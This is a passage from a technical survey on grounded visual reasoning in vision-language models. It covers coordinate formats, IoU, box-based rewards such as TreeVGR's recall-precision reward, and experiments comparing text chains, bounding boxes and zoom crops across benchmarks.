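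Whole numbers may have an advantage because the underlying language model already tended to use them. When the researchers asked it to locate an object from a description, without an image, it answered in whole numbers. Scaled coordinates also did better than pixel coordinates in all three formats tested with both. With scaling, a number such as 50 marks the middle of a picture of any size, so the model needs to learn fewer values.

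A coarse scale loses precision on large images. In a photograph 4,000 pixels wide, one step on a scale of 0 to 100 covers 40 pixels, the whole width of the umbrella, while one step on a scale of 0 to 1,000 covers 4 pixels.

When a model is trained to write box coordinates as digits and the correct digit is 7, the usual training objective penalises an 8 as much as a 2, although the 8 puts the edge of the box much closer to the right place. Kang and colleagues tried giving partial credit for nearby digits, but the results were generally slightly worse.

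*CoME-VL* (2026) still uses reserved tokens. It divides each axis into 1,000 bins and gives each bin its own token, so a box needs only four coordinate tokens. Software then converts the bins back to pixels. Kang and colleagues tested ten new digit tokens rather than one token per position, so their result may not apply to this design.

### Measuring the overlap between two boxes

The standard measure of how well a predicted box fits the correct one is intersection over union (IoU):

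IoU = area of overlap / (area of box A + area of box B − area of overlap)

Suppose the correct box is (10, 10, 50, 50) and the model writes (20, 20, 60, 60). Each box is 40 by 40, with an area of 1,600. They overlap from 20 to 50 in both directions, so the overlap is 30 by 30, with an area of 900. Together they cover 1,600 + 1,600 − 900 = 2,300, so the IoU is 900 / 2,300, or about 0.39. Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that don't touch score 0.

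Benchmarks often count a box as correct if its IoU is above 0.5, so this one would fail, although it is only 10 pixels off in each direction. The same error on 400-by-400-pixel boxes would give an IoU of 0.91. This standard is therefore much harder to meet for small objects.

IoU is also an imperfect guide to whether a box is useful. A 200-by-200-pixel box around a 100-by-100-pixel object scores only 0.25, but cropping to it would show the whole object. A box that covers only the left 60% of a price label scores 0.6 but may cut off the last digits.

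### Visual CoT: predict a box, then answer with a crop

Shao, Qian and colleagues (2024), in *Visual CoT*, trained a model to answer in two turns:

1. The model receives the image and the question, with a request for the box of "the region that can help you answer the question better".
2. It writes the four coordinates of a box.
3. Software cuts a square out of the original image, centred on the box.
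4. The vision encoder and projector convert this crop into a second set of visual tokens.
5. The model receives both sets of tokens and the question again, and answers.

The square extends a distance s from the centre in each direction, where

s = max(w/2, h/2, R/2)

Here w and h are the width and height of the box, and R is the input size of the encoder. For the jar on the right, w is 110 and h is 200. With an encoder that takes 336 by 336 pixels, s is 168, and the crop would be [287, 172, 623, 508]. The photograph is 480 pixels high, so the software moves the square up by 28 pixels, to [287, 144, 623, 480]. The jar takes up a fairly small part of this crop, which leaves some room for small errors in the model's box.

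The crops come from the correct boxes during training but from the model's predicted boxes at test time. Multimodal-CoT had a similar mismatch, since its second model trained only on correct rationales. In both cases, the model gets little training in detecting errors in the first step.

The method also uses only one box per question. The crop above leaves out the jar on the left, so to compare the jars' sizes, the model would have to use the original image or choose a single box around both.

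The training set has 438,000 questions with bounding boxes, of which about 98,000 also have detailed reasoning steps. In one of these, the question is what appliance is to the right of the cabinet. The steps are to find the cabinet, look to its right, look for an appliance there and name it. The box is [163, 44, 206, 67] and the answer is a microwave. The steps read more like a general procedure than a description of the picture, and only the box ties them to this image. Shao and colleagues report that the dataset's boxes cover about 13% of the image on average, so most of a typical image is irrelevant to its question.

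### VoCoT: reusing the features of each object

Some questions depend on several objects. In an example from Li and colleagues, a man in a restaurant is pointing at someone, and the question is why. Their model writes a box for each of the man, the person he is pointing at, a third person he is looking at, and the food this third person is holding. It concludes that the man is telling a waiter who ordered the food. GPT-4V mistook the man for the waiter.

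In this format, each important object appears as a short description, followed by its coordinates and then visual tokens for that part of the image. The model writes the description and coordinates, and a mechanism called RefBind adds the visual tokens once the model writes the marker that closes the coordinates.

RefBind copies the encoder's existing vectors for the patches that the box touches, rather than making a crop. For a dog at (0.27, 0.08, 0.92, 0.81) on a simplified grid of five by five patches, the box touches the last four columns and all five rows, so RefBind copies 20 of the 25 vectors. It inserts these into the sequence directly after the coordinates, where the next steps of the chain can attend to them.

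Copying requires no extra encoding, and the copied vectors still carry information about the rest of the picture. But they lack detail about very small objects, such as the umbrella, just as the originals do.

### Argus: searching for a region before answering

*ARGUS*, by Man, Huang and colleagues, tests both approaches in one system. Their model, Argus, searches for the region most relevant to the question and writes its bounding box as text, with coordinates from 0 to 1. For a question about the brand of a mug on a table, it writes (0.96, 0.45, 0.99, 0.61). It then receives visual tokens for that region and answers "Starbucks".

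The researchers compared three ways of using the box. The model could continue with only the coordinates, receive a newly encoded crop, or receive the existing tokens for the patches that the box touches:

| After writing the box | V* | TextVQA | ChartQA | Added visual tokens | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates only | 63.9% | 71.6% | 70.4% | 0 | not given |
| New crop | 68.1% | 71.4% | 71.8% | 1,024 | 827 ms |
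| Existing tokens | 67.0% | 73.9% | 72.7% | 26 | 492 ms |

Using the crop worked best on the small details of V*, while reusing existing tokens worked better on text and charts and required far less computation. Man and colleagues suggest that existing tokens retain information about the region's position in the whole image, which a crop can lose.

A model that reuses existing image tokens depends more on how well the image was first encoded than one that encodes a new crop. Argus normally combines three vision encoders. With only one, its accuracy on V* fell by 11.5 points when it reused tokens, but by 4.2 points when it encoded a new crop.

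Widening the region to a square that included more of its surroundings helped the crop method on all the benchmarks tested. When the model reused tokens instead, the wider region lowered accuracy on TextVQA by 3.1 points, perhaps because it brought in irrelevant words.

### Where the region annotations come from

Training a model to write useful boxes usually requires examples with boxes, and few question datasets include them. Researchers get these boxes from three main sources.

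Some boxes come from people who annotated images for another purpose. Flickr30k, for example, has captions with boxes for most of the objects they mention. Shao and colleagues kept these boxes and had GPT-4 write questions about the smaller objects. For questions about relations, they boxed the object that the question asks about. For the question "What material is the desk to the left of the woman made of?", the box contains the desk but need not contain the woman, although a model has to find her to identify the desk.

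Detectors can produce boxes on a larger scale. For documents, Shao and colleagues used text-recognition software to find and box the words that match the answer. This takes little effort, but if the answer is "12" and the number appears twice on the page, a match alone can't show which one is relevant. They added a filter to improve the boxes. For Qwen3-VL's training data, Qwen2.5-VL proposed objects in unlabelled images. Qwen2.5-VL and a specialised detector, Grounding DINO, then located them, and the team filtered out uncertain or inaccurate results.

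The third source is a model that writes chains around known boxes or adds boxes to chains. Of VoCoT's 80,000 training examples, 72,000 come from GQA, which stores each question as a series of operations on a scene graph. One series might find the laptop, then the cup to its left, then the cup's colour. Simple rules turn these operations into sentences and insert the coordinates. For another 6,000 examples, GPT-4V received a question, its answer and the objects' locations, and wrote the reasoning that leads to the answer. For the last 2,000, it wrote the questions as well. Most of the chains therefore follow fixed patterns, and many of the others explain an answer that GPT-4V had been given.

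Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Traceable Evidence Enhanced Visual Grounded Reasoning*, started from an existing set of 158,000 machine-written chains with boxes. They kept about 35,000 that had more than one box and converted the scaled coordinates to pixels, because their model, based on Qwen2.5-VL, outputs pixel coordinates. To teach the model to correct its own mistakes, they inserted a random wrong box into 4,700 of these chains, followed by "Wait, this box seems to be wrong". However, a random box is probably much easier to recognise as wrong than a box around a similar object nearby.

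### GRIT: learning to write boxes without correct boxes

Reinforcement learning can reduce the need for annotations. Fan, He and colleagues (2025), in *GRIT*, used only 20 questions with images and answers, half-way between a prompt and a normal training set in scale. They had no example chains, and the reward never checked where the boxes were. For each attempt, the model could earn:

- 0.5 for each of two correctly marked passages of reasoning
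- 0.5 for including at least one box in a valid format
- 0.5 on counting questions, if the number of boxes equalled the correct count
- 1 if GPT-4o judged the answer correct, plus up to 0.1 for similar wording to the reference answer

A box in an empty corner earns the same reward as one around the right object, but training still improved the boxes. When Qwen2.5-VL-3B was prompted to reason with boxes before training, its average IoU was 0.11 on counting questions and 0.27 on GQA. After training, the averages were 0.45 and 0.49. IoU here measures the overlap between the combined area of all the predicted boxes and the combined area of all the correct ones.

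Fan and colleagues explain that the model could already locate objects and reason, but had trouble doing both in one reply. Twenty questions could be enough to teach it to combine these skills, especially since training repeated them hundreds of times, but would hardly be enough to teach it to locate objects from scratch.

The model receives no crop or copied tokens after writing a box, so the coordinates can help only by influencing the text that follows. The researchers deleted the boxes from the first part of 100 chains and had the model continue. The model attended less to the image than it did with the boxes in place. This suggests that the boxes direct attention back to the image, though more attention doesn't guarantee a better answer.

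The resulting chains vary. When asked whether a truck is beneath a cat, the model gives a box for the truck, describes the cat as on top of it, and answers yes. When asked how many zebras are in a photograph, it gives a count of six, lists seven boxes, and then reports that the coordinates cover all the zebras. The photograph shows seven zebras, which matches the number of boxes but not the stated count.

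Fan and colleagues also tested whether the boxes matched the text by drawing them on the image. They gave GPT-4o one copy with the model's boxes and another with the same number of random boxes, and asked it which copy fitted the reasoning. GRIT's chains did better than those from prompting or ordinary fine-tuning, but worse than chains written by people. Random boxes are easy to beat, so a chain can pass this test even if its boxes are only roughly placed.

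### A reward for finding the right boxes and no others

If the correct boxes are available, the reward can score location directly. Wang and colleagues' model, TreeVGR, earns one point for a correct answer, one for the right format and up to one for its boxes. With M correct boxes b₁ … b_M and N predicted boxes b̂₁ … b̂_N, the box reward is

R_box = ½ × [ (1/M) × Σₖ maxᵢ IoU(b̂ᵢ, bₖ) + (1/N) × Σᵢ maxₖ IoU(b̂ᵢ, bₖ) ]

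The first sum matches each correct box to the predicted box that fits it best, so it measures how well the model found everything it should have (recall). The second matches each predicted box to the correct box that fits it best, so it measures how much of what the model predicted is correct (precision).

Suppose the correct boxes are those of the two jars. The model's box for the left jar has an IoU of 0.8 and its box for the right jar has 0.6. If it also boxes a patch of bare wall, recall stays at (0.8 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.70, but precision falls to (0.8 + 0.6 + 0) / 3 = 0.47. The reward drops from 0.70 to 0.58:

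| Predicted boxes | Recall | Precision | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both jars | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Both jars and bare wall | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Left jar only | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Both jars, with the left one repeated | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last row shows that repeating the best box raises the reward slightly, because the formula doesn't check whether two predictions refer to the same object.

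Both halves of the formula matter in practice. Wang and colleagues trained versions with different rewards and tested them on TreeBench, their set of 405 difficult questions about small objects in crowded scenes:

| Box reward | Accuracy | Average IoU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 0.27 |
| Recall only | 0.0% | 0.78 |
| Precision only | 45.4% | 0.21 |
| Both | 50.4% | 0.44 |

When the reward used only recall, an extra box could never lower it, so the model learned to list boxes endlessly and never reached an answer. Its average IoU was still the highest of all, so average IoU evidently doesn't penalise extra boxes and is a poor guide to quality on its own. When the reward used only precision, the model often left out objects it needed.

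The box reward also gives GRPO a training signal when the attempts at a question are all correct or all wrong, because they can still differ in how well they locate the objects.

#### Using grounded chains to train text-only ones

*iVGR* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same box reward but doesn't require boxes in the final response, because the researchers found that models trained to write boxes often answered slightly better without them. For each training question, the model writes one group of chains with boxes and another with only text. The box reward applies to the first group. Text-only chains get a reward for agreeing with the best chain with boxes so far, if that chain has a correct answer and a box reward above 0.3.

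A language model scores how well the text-only chain agrees with the grounded chain. It gives 1 if both describe the same visual content, 0.7 if the text-only chain either omits or adds details, 0.3 if it does both, and 0 if it contradicts the grounded chain. About 77% of the training questions eventually had a grounded chain good enough to serve as the reference.

The method still needs correct boxes for training. Zhang and colleagues suggest reusing data made for object detection or having detectors supply approximate boxes.

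The trained model can also work with crops. It first writes a grounded chain, and software then crops the image to each box in the chain and to the smallest rectangle that contains all the boxes, called the "union crop". The model then reasons in text from the original image and all the crops. For the two jars, the union crop would be [60, 80, 510, 440]. It preserves their relative sizes and positions, whereas separate crops enlarged to the same dimensions could make the small jar look as big as the large one.

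## Whether tying reasoning to regions improves answers

Models that tie their reasoning to image regions often answer more accurately than the models they started from. This may be because training with regions makes a model better at finding and reading the relevant part of an image, whatever format it later answers in. Writing the regions while answering may also help. Most experiments change both the training and the answer format at once. For example, ChartPoint's advantage over text chains came from models that had trained on boxes and also wrote them when answering.

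Let A(t, w) be the accuracy of a model that trained on chains of type t and writes chains of type w when it answers. Then

effect of training = A(regions, text) − A(text, text)

effect of writing = A(regions, regions) − A(regions, text)

The usual comparison, A(regions, regions) − A(text, text), is the sum of these. It can be positive even if writing the regions lowers accuracy.

An early example is *Shikra* (2023), in which Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained versions of one model on computer-generated scenes of simple shapes. Plain chains of thought did worse than direct answers, while chains with coordinates did better than direct answers. Each version answered in the format it had trained on, so the experiment couldn't separate the effect of training on a format from the effect of answering in it.

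### Asking region-trained models for plain text

Zhang and colleagues, who developed iVGR, separated them by changing only the prompt. They took two finished models based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. DeepEyes learned through reinforcement learning to crop the image and look again, while TreeVGR writes boxes and receives no crop. Both answered eight sets of questions in their usual grounded format and then with plain text chains, which neither had specifically trained to write:

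| Benchmark | Base model, text | DeepEyes, text | DeepEyes, crops | TreeVGR, text | TreeVGR, boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* | 78.5% | 81.7% | 82.7% | 84.3% | 83.8% |
| HR-Bench 4K | 69.0% | 74.9% | 75.1% | 76.9% | 77.1% |
| HR-Bench 8K | 65.1% | 73.1% | 72.6% | 74.7% | 73.1% |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite | 44.5% | 53.5% | 53.2% | 54.7% | 54.9% |
| POPE | 86.3% | 89.2% | 87.7% | 88.4% | 87.3% |
| RealWorldQA | 68.1% | 69.7% | 69.4% | 69.5% | 67.3% |
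| CV-Bench 2D | 75.7% | 77.9% | 75.0% | 77.7% | 76.6% |
| CV-Bench 3D | 73.6% | 80.8% | 77.3% | 79.3% | 77.2% |
| Average | 70.1% | 75.1% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 74.7% |

On average, both models beat the base model in either format, but they scored higher with plain text. Crops helped DeepEyes on V* and HR-Bench 4K, and boxes helped TreeVGR on HR-Bench 4K and MME-RealWorld-Lite. The largest of these advantages over plain text was one point on V*, or two of its 191 questions. Plain text had its largest advantage, 3.5 points, with DeepEyes on the depth and distance questions in CV-Bench 3D. With the grounded format, DeepEyes scored below the untrained base model on CV-Bench 2D, as did TreeVGR on RealWorldQA.

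The researchers then marked the correct regions in HR-Bench 8K by hand and grouped the questions by how well each model's boxes fitted those regions. For DeepEyes, cropping beat plain text when the crops had an IoU above 0.5 but did worse when they fitted badly, perhaps because the model had to reason from an irrelevant piece of the image. TreeVGR did worse with boxes at every level of IoU, so poorly fitting boxes can't fully explain its results. Zhang and colleagues suggest that writing coordinates interferes with answering the question. That fits the results, but they didn't test it directly.

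### Training effects and writing effects

Part of the improvement over the base model could come from reinforcement learning in general. To check this, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned one model on a mixture of grounded and text chains, then continued with reinforcement learning on different kinds of chain. The average accuracy on five benchmarks was:

| Reinforcement learning on | Answering in text | Answering with boxes |
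|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 67.1% | 66.5% |
| Text chains | 69.1% | not given |
| Chains with boxes | 71.1% | 70.8% |
| Both, with the full iVGR method | 72.4% | 71.5% |

Training with boxes therefore raised the score by 2.0 points (71.1 − 69.1), and writing them lowered it by 0.3 (70.8 − 71.1). Researchers who made only the usual comparison would have found a gain of 1.7 points and might have credited it to writing boxes. The drop from writing boxes is small and could be chance in any one row, but it appears in all three rows that allow the comparison.

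The 2.0 points are only a rough estimate of the training effect. The model trained on boxes also received a reward based on the correct locations, which gave it information the text-only version did not get. But both versions started from a model already trained on 32,000 grounded chains and only 3,000 text chains, so the text-only version also had plenty of practice with regions.

iVGR builds on these results by rewarding text chains for agreeing with good grounded ones. Training on both kinds of chain without this reward gave 71.0%, about the same as training on boxes alone. The reward raised accuracy to 71.5%, and keeping the best grounded chain found so far for each question raised it to 72.4%. Some of that gain may have little to do with location. Even when the reference chains had boxes with an IoU below 0.1, accuracy was 71.5%, half a point higher than with no agreement reward.

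When Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered in text, the finished method raised its score on the eight benchmarks in the first table from 70.1% to 76.6%. The method also raised Qwen3-VL-8B from 76.2% to 80.6% and its 32-billion-parameter version from 79.6% to 82.9%. The trained 7-billion-parameter model attended more to the image in its last layer than versions trained on only one kind of chain. This is consistent with the idea that it learned to locate things without writing coordinates, though attention is only indirect evidence of what information a model uses.

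#### Crops after training

Crops could still help a model that doesn't benefit from writing boxes. Giving the 7-billion-parameter iVGR model crops of its own boxes, plus one crop around all of them, raised its average on V* and the two versions of HR-Bench from 80.1% to 82.7%.

The same test with Qwen3-VL-8B shows how much training and cropping overlap:

| Qwen3-VL-8B | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K | Average |
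|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 82.7% | 76.5% | 70.4% | 76.5% |
| Untrained, with a crop tool | 90.1% | 82.3% | 78.0% | 83.5% |
| iVGR | 90.1% | 82.0% | 80.1% | 84.1% |
| iVGR, separate crops | 89.5% | 83.5% | 78.0% | 83.7% |
| iVGR, separate and combined crops | 93.2% | 84.3% | 79.3% | 85.6% |

A crop tool improved the untrained model by 7.0 points, almost as much as training did. After training, crops added at most 1.5 points, and separate crops alone slightly lowered the average. Training and cropping seem to fix many of the same errors.

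*What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models trained with reinforcement learning to use a crop-and-zoom tool. Most of their improvement comes from answering better without the tool. Training also makes the tool less harmful, but does little to increase the number of errors the tool corrects.

### Reasoning can also get in the way of locating

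If writing coordinates interferes with answering, a chain of thought might also make a model worse at locating objects. Yan, Chen and Zou (2026), in *Start Small, Think Big*, tested this on visual grounding, where the model draws a box around whatever a phrase describes. They trained models with GRPO either to give the box immediately or to reason first.

Reasoning before answering produced less accurate bounding boxes than answering directly. The direct version reached an average IoU of 0.356 with only 40 training examples and 0.396 with a larger training set, while the version that reasoned first reached 0.343 with 239 examples. In one example, where the phrase described furniture for watching television or a film, a trained model boxed the right piece when it answered directly but the wrong one when it reasoned first.

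Longer chains also tended to earn lower rewards, with a correlation of −0.44. Yan and colleagues offer a simple model of why. If a chain has C independent steps, and step c succeeds with probability p_c, then

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_C

If each step independently has a 95% chance of success, a chain of four steps succeeds 81% of the time and a chain of twelve only 54%. Real steps aren't independent, though, and a model can correct an earlier mistake. The correlation may also exist because harder phrases lead to longer chains. The researchers treat length as a sign of difficulty and train on examples with short chains first.

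These training sets are very small. The score also measures only the accuracy of the box, so a chain that makes the box worse could still help with a question that needs several inferences. But the result makes it more plausible that locating and reasoning compete when a model has to do both in one reply.

### Grounded chains for counting and spatial questions

A month after iVGR, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026) published what looks like the opposite result in *Thinking with Visual Grounding*. They trained Gemma3-4B, a small open model from Google, to write text chains, chains with boxes or chains with points, and the versions with boxes or points did far better than the text version.

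They made the training data from 24,645 existing questions about counting and spatial relations:

1. A larger vision-language model writes a chain for each question, a second model retries the failures, and only chains with correct answers remain.
2. A language model lists the objects that each chain depends on, with enough context to tell similar ones apart, such as "red car" and "in the back row".
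3. An agent finds each object with SAM 3, a program that outlines whatever a short phrase names. The agent can reword the phrase, inspect the outlines and choose among them, but can't write coordinates itself.
4. Software turns each outline into a box and also into a point. The point is the place inside the outline farthest from its edge, so it always lies on the object.
5. A language model marks where the chain mentions each object, and software fills in the coordinates.

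This produced 19,909 chains that refer to 72,381 objects. The text, box and point versions have the same questions, answers and underlying reasoning, so their fine-tuning data is unusually well matched.

Reinforcement learning followed, with an optional reward for location. For boxes, the reward is the average IoU over the objects that the original chain used. For points, it is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

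where TP is the number of objects with a point of their own, FP the number of surplus or misplaced points, and FN the number of objects without a point. Suppose there are three umbrellas, and the model puts one point on the first and two on the second. Then TP is 2, FP is 1 and FN is 1, so the score is 4/6, or 0.67. Unlike TreeVGR's reward, neither version penalises boxes or points for additional objects, because the model may have good reason to mention something that the original chain didn't. A cap on the number of marked objects prevents endless lists.

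TallyBench and CountQA test counting, and the other four benchmarks test spatial relations:

| Model | TallyBench | CountQA | VSR | EmbSpatial | SpatialMQA | MultihopSpatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B, untrained | 33.3% | 9.9% | 56.7% | 49.1% | 25.4% | 22.7% |
| Text chains | 21.7% | 4.3% | 51.8% | 20.5% | 14.2% | 4.8% |
| Boxes | 37.2% | 10.7% | 66.8% | 57.6% | 37.6% | 34.9% |
| Boxes, with location reward | 38.8% | 11.2% | 68.1% | 59.9% | 38.7% | 37.7% |
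| Points | 39.0% | 12.3% | 65.4% | 60.3% | 39.1% | 37.0% |
| Points, with location reward | 39.3% | 11.7% | 64.7% | 60.9% | 39.0% | 37.0% |
| Gemma3-27B, untrained | not given | not given | 69.3% | 62.1% | 39.0% | 30.9% |

The best grounded versions came close to the much larger Gemma3-27B on two of the spatial benchmarks and beat it on the other two. Points worked better than boxes for counting, but neither had a clear advantage on spatial questions.

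#### Why the results differ from iVGR's

Question type doesn't explain the difference, because CV-Bench also covers counting, relative position and depth, and DeepEyes and TreeVGR both did better on it with text.

The baseline, which trained on text chains, did worse than the untrained model on all six benchmarks. Its responses became steadily shorter during reinforcement learning, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that it stopped exploring enough to improve. The 17-point gap on TallyBench therefore mostly shows that one training run failed. The researchers suggest that the coordinate tags, and the reward for formatting them correctly, kept the grounded versions stable. If so, the tags helped training in a way that may have little to do with how well the model sees the image.

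The untrained model is a better baseline in one respect, because it hadn't collapsed. The grounded versions beat it by about 1 to 6 points on counting questions and 8 to 15 on spatial questions. But unlike the untrained model, the trained versions had extra training on this kind of question, using other parts of VSR, SpatialMQA and MultihopSpatial.

The location reward is a cleaner test of training because the format is the same with and without it. It raised the box version's accuracy on all six benchmarks, by 0.5 to 2.8 points. It had no consistent effect on the point version, possibly because a point gets the same score anywhere on an object, which gives the model less to learn from.

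The grounded models never answered with plain text chains, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of writing regions when answering. It compares models that used regions in both training and answering with models that used only text in both. The models using regions also scored higher in the iVGR experiment, so the two papers are compatible. Both support training with regions, but only iVGR's results bear on whether to write them when answering.

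### Four ways to describe a path through a maze

Mazes allow a more controlled comparison because software can generate the correct reasoning in any format. Du, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Necessity of Lengthy Chain-of-Thought in Vision-centric Reasoning Generalization*, used square grids with walls between some neighbouring cells. Qwen2.5-VL-7B initially solved fewer than 10% of four-by-four mazes, so it had little existing skill that could confound the results.

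Take a maze of three by three cells in an image 300 pixels wide, with a path from the top left to the bottom right. The four formats would record the path like this:

| Format | Record of the path |
|---|---|
| Language | East, south, south, east |
| Coordinates | [50, 50], [150, 50], [150, 150], [150, 250], [250, 250] |
| Drawing | The same coordinates, with software drawing the line so far and returning the image after each step |
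| Barest | (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 2), (3, 2), (3, 3) |

In the first three formats, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote reasoning to accompany the path. The coordinate chains also included wrong turns and corrections. The barest format lists only the row and column of each cell, without explanation or pixel positions.

The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model on 8,000 examples in each format. They then applied GRPO with another 20,000 mazes for up to 1,000 steps, long enough for accuracy to level off. A path earned the accuracy reward if it connected the start to the end without crossing a wall. They kept the vision encoder frozen, so any improvement had to come from the language model.

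The main experiment trained models on 4×4 to 6×6 mazes and tested them on 7×7 mazes. Every fine-tuned model eventually solved all its training mazes, while reinforcement learning without fine-tuning tended to collapse. Models learned in about half as many steps with drawing as with language, but drawing's final accuracy was no higher than that of language or coordinates. The most minimal format started out more accurate than the full coordinate chains, and models learned even faster with it than with drawing.

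Du and colleagues ran two further tests of generalisation, comparing only the barest format with drawing. In the first, they trained the models only on six-by-six mazes and tested them on seven-by-seven ones. In the second, they fine-tuned the models on mazes up to six by six, trained them further on seven-by-seven to nine-by-nine mazes, and tested them on ten-by-ten ones. The barest format did better in both tests. The models that used drawing stopped improving after about 800 training steps.

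The researchers conclude that short chains with minimal grounding generalise best. The result is real, but the barest format is grounded only in a loose sense. Its list of cells is also the answer to the maze, so the model is arguably answering directly. A maze is also unusual because its answer spells out every step, whereas the answer "purple" to a question about an umbrella shows none of the steps behind it.

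They found a similar pattern on photographs. Here the shortest format was a direct answer with no coordinates at all, and the alternative was to crop the relevant region:

| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | V* | HR-Bench 4K |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.3% | 72.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with crops | 83.3% | 72.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with direct answers | 85.9% | 74.1% |

The difference on V* is only five questions. Still, with the same kind of training, the model that never cropped learned at least as much as the one that did. This fits the results for DeepEyes.

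### Where zooming helps, dataset by dataset

*VisReason* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the best case for looking at regions while answering. Its 489,000 training examples come mostly from expanding the Visual CoT data of Shao and colleagues. In each round, the model describes the scene, gives a bounding box and explains its choice. Software then returns the cropped region for the next round. Large objects need only one round, and most other examples take two or three.

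After fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on these examples, the researchers had the same trained model answer either directly or by zooming. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 0 to 1:

| Dataset | Base model, direct | Trained, direct | Trained, zooming | Effect of zooming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Images (relations) | 0.498 | 0.499 | 0.805 | +0.306 |
| Birds-200-2011 | 0.681 | 0.709 | 0.831 | +0.122 |
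| GQA | 0.651 | 0.648 | 0.670 | +0.022 |
| Flickr30k | 0.772 | 0.764 | 0.777 | +0.013 |
| Visual7W | 0.690 | 0.693 | 0.698 | +0.005 |
| TextCaps | 0.871 | 0.862 | 0.847 | −0.015 |
| SROIE (receipts) | 0.987 | 0.986 | 0.966 | −0.020 |
| DUDE (documents) | 0.817 | 0.813 | 0.786 | −0.027 |
| TextVQA | 0.952 | 0.952 | 0.922 | −0.030 |
| DocVQA | 0.964 | 0.959 | 0.928 | −0.031 |
| VSR (relations) | 0.705 | 0.716 | 0.654 | −0.062 |
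| Weighted average | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.802 | +0.033 |

Zooming helped most with relations in Open Images and with identifying bird species, which can differ in small markings. It hurt on every dataset about text. Li and colleagues attribute this mainly to long responses being graded with scoring designed for short answers. Their own check of the training data suggests that unfaithful explanations were another cause. Only about 72% of the explanations for text and documents were faithful to the image, compared with at least 98% in the other groups, partly because crops can leave out a document's layout. A similar problem may explain the result on VSR, where a crop around one object can remove the object it relates to.

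Almost all of the average gain comes from Open Images, and without it the weighted average is practically the same with zooming as without. The Open Images score may also depend on familiarity with the dataset. Shao and colleagues' older model, which had trained on the same source, scored 0.822 on Open Images but averaged only 0.614 overall. When Li and colleagues removed the bird and spatial datasets from training, the zooming model's Open Images score fell to 0.250, half the untrained model's score.

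This pattern is almost the reverse of iVGR's. The trained VisReason model did no better than its base model when it answered directly, so training with regions had brought no general improvement. The training methods differ, and imitating example chains may change a model's general abilities less than reinforcement learning does. The comparisons also differ, because Zhang and colleagues replaced grounded chains with text chains, while Li and colleagues replaced them with direct answers. The effect of "zooming" in the VisReason comparison therefore includes any contribution from the written reasoning.

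Zooming also lets one mistake cause others. If the first crop misses the object, the model chooses its next region from the wrong part of the image, and VisReason doesn't teach it to zoom back out.

### What a zoom adds

A zoom removes the background, encodes the region with more visual tokens, and may restore detail lost when the model shrank the original image. *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates these changes using Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B.

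They first collected 2,753 wrong answers that a zoom into the correct region fixed and a zoom into a random region of the same size did not. They then looked for the cheapest change that would fix each one. The shares below are for images shrunk to about one-seventeenth of their original number of pixels:

| Cheapest change that fixed the answer | V* | ZoomBench |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing the region's existing visual tokens | 13% | 12% |
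| Removing the background, or encoding the region again at the same size | 21% | 15% |
| Enlarging the pixels that the model had already received | 42% | 32% |
| Supplying new pixels from the original image | 23% | 41% |

Enlarging a region's existing pixels spreads it over more tokens but adds no information. In an image of 448 by 448 pixels, a small object might take up 3 by 3 of the 256 tokens. Enlarging it to fill all 256 makes it √(256/9), or 5.3, times as wide and high. In one photograph, Qwen2.5-VL could name the colour of a purple bag only after enlargement, although the purple was visible at the smaller size. Other cases needed new pixels from the original image. With every other option, the model called a shape on a sail a bird, and only the original pixels showed that it was a spider.

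Models needed new pixels more often for text, in 50% of TextVQA cases at about the same level of shrinking. When images were shrunk less, to about a quarter of their original pixels, the figure fell to 23% for TextVQA and 12% for V*. Enlarging objects helped models use the existing pixels better up to 6–12 times the original width and height, but enlarging text stopped helping at about 4 times and made it harder to read beyond that.

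These findings help explain why writing a box does so little by itself to improve answers. The coordinates don't enlarge the region or supply new pixels. Reusing existing tokens fixed relatively few errors here, but these three models had not learned to use repeated tokens, whereas VoCoT and Argus trained their models to do so.

#### When a zoom makes the answer worse

Zooming into the correct region also turned some right answers wrong: 2–4% of questions on V* and TextVQA, and 3–6% on ZoomBench. Whether this matters depends on how well the model could see the image to begin with. Two models answered 1,000 TextVQA questions at different resolutions:

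| Model and first image | Accuracy before zoom | Accuracy after zoom | Answers fixed | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one-eighteenth of the pixels | 43.9% | 70.1% | 237 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a quarter of the pixels | 68.5% | 77.3% | 89 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, full resolution | 76.4% | 78.6% | 21 | 30 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, one-seventeenth of the pixels | 44.1% | 68.7% | 239 | 24 |
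| Qwen3-VL-8B, a quarter of the pixels | 66.5% | 75.6% | 111 | 44 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, full resolution | 75.3% | 75.2% | 19 | 39 |

At full resolution, the zoom made more answers worse than it fixed. These counts exaggerate the harm somewhat, because an answer counted as fixed only if a random zoom failed to fix it, while answers made worse had no such condition. Overall accuracy still rose by 2.2 points for Qwen2.5-VL and barely changed for Qwen3-VL, so zooming helps little when a model can already read the text.

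#### Who chooses the region

All these zooms used the correct region. Correct regions can help even without written reasoning. *Bounding Boxes to Improve Small Language Model Performance on Vision-Based Grading Tasks* (2026) found that bounding boxes raised the accuracy of every model tested and, for most models, worked best without chain of thought. They also required fewer tokens than processing the full image.

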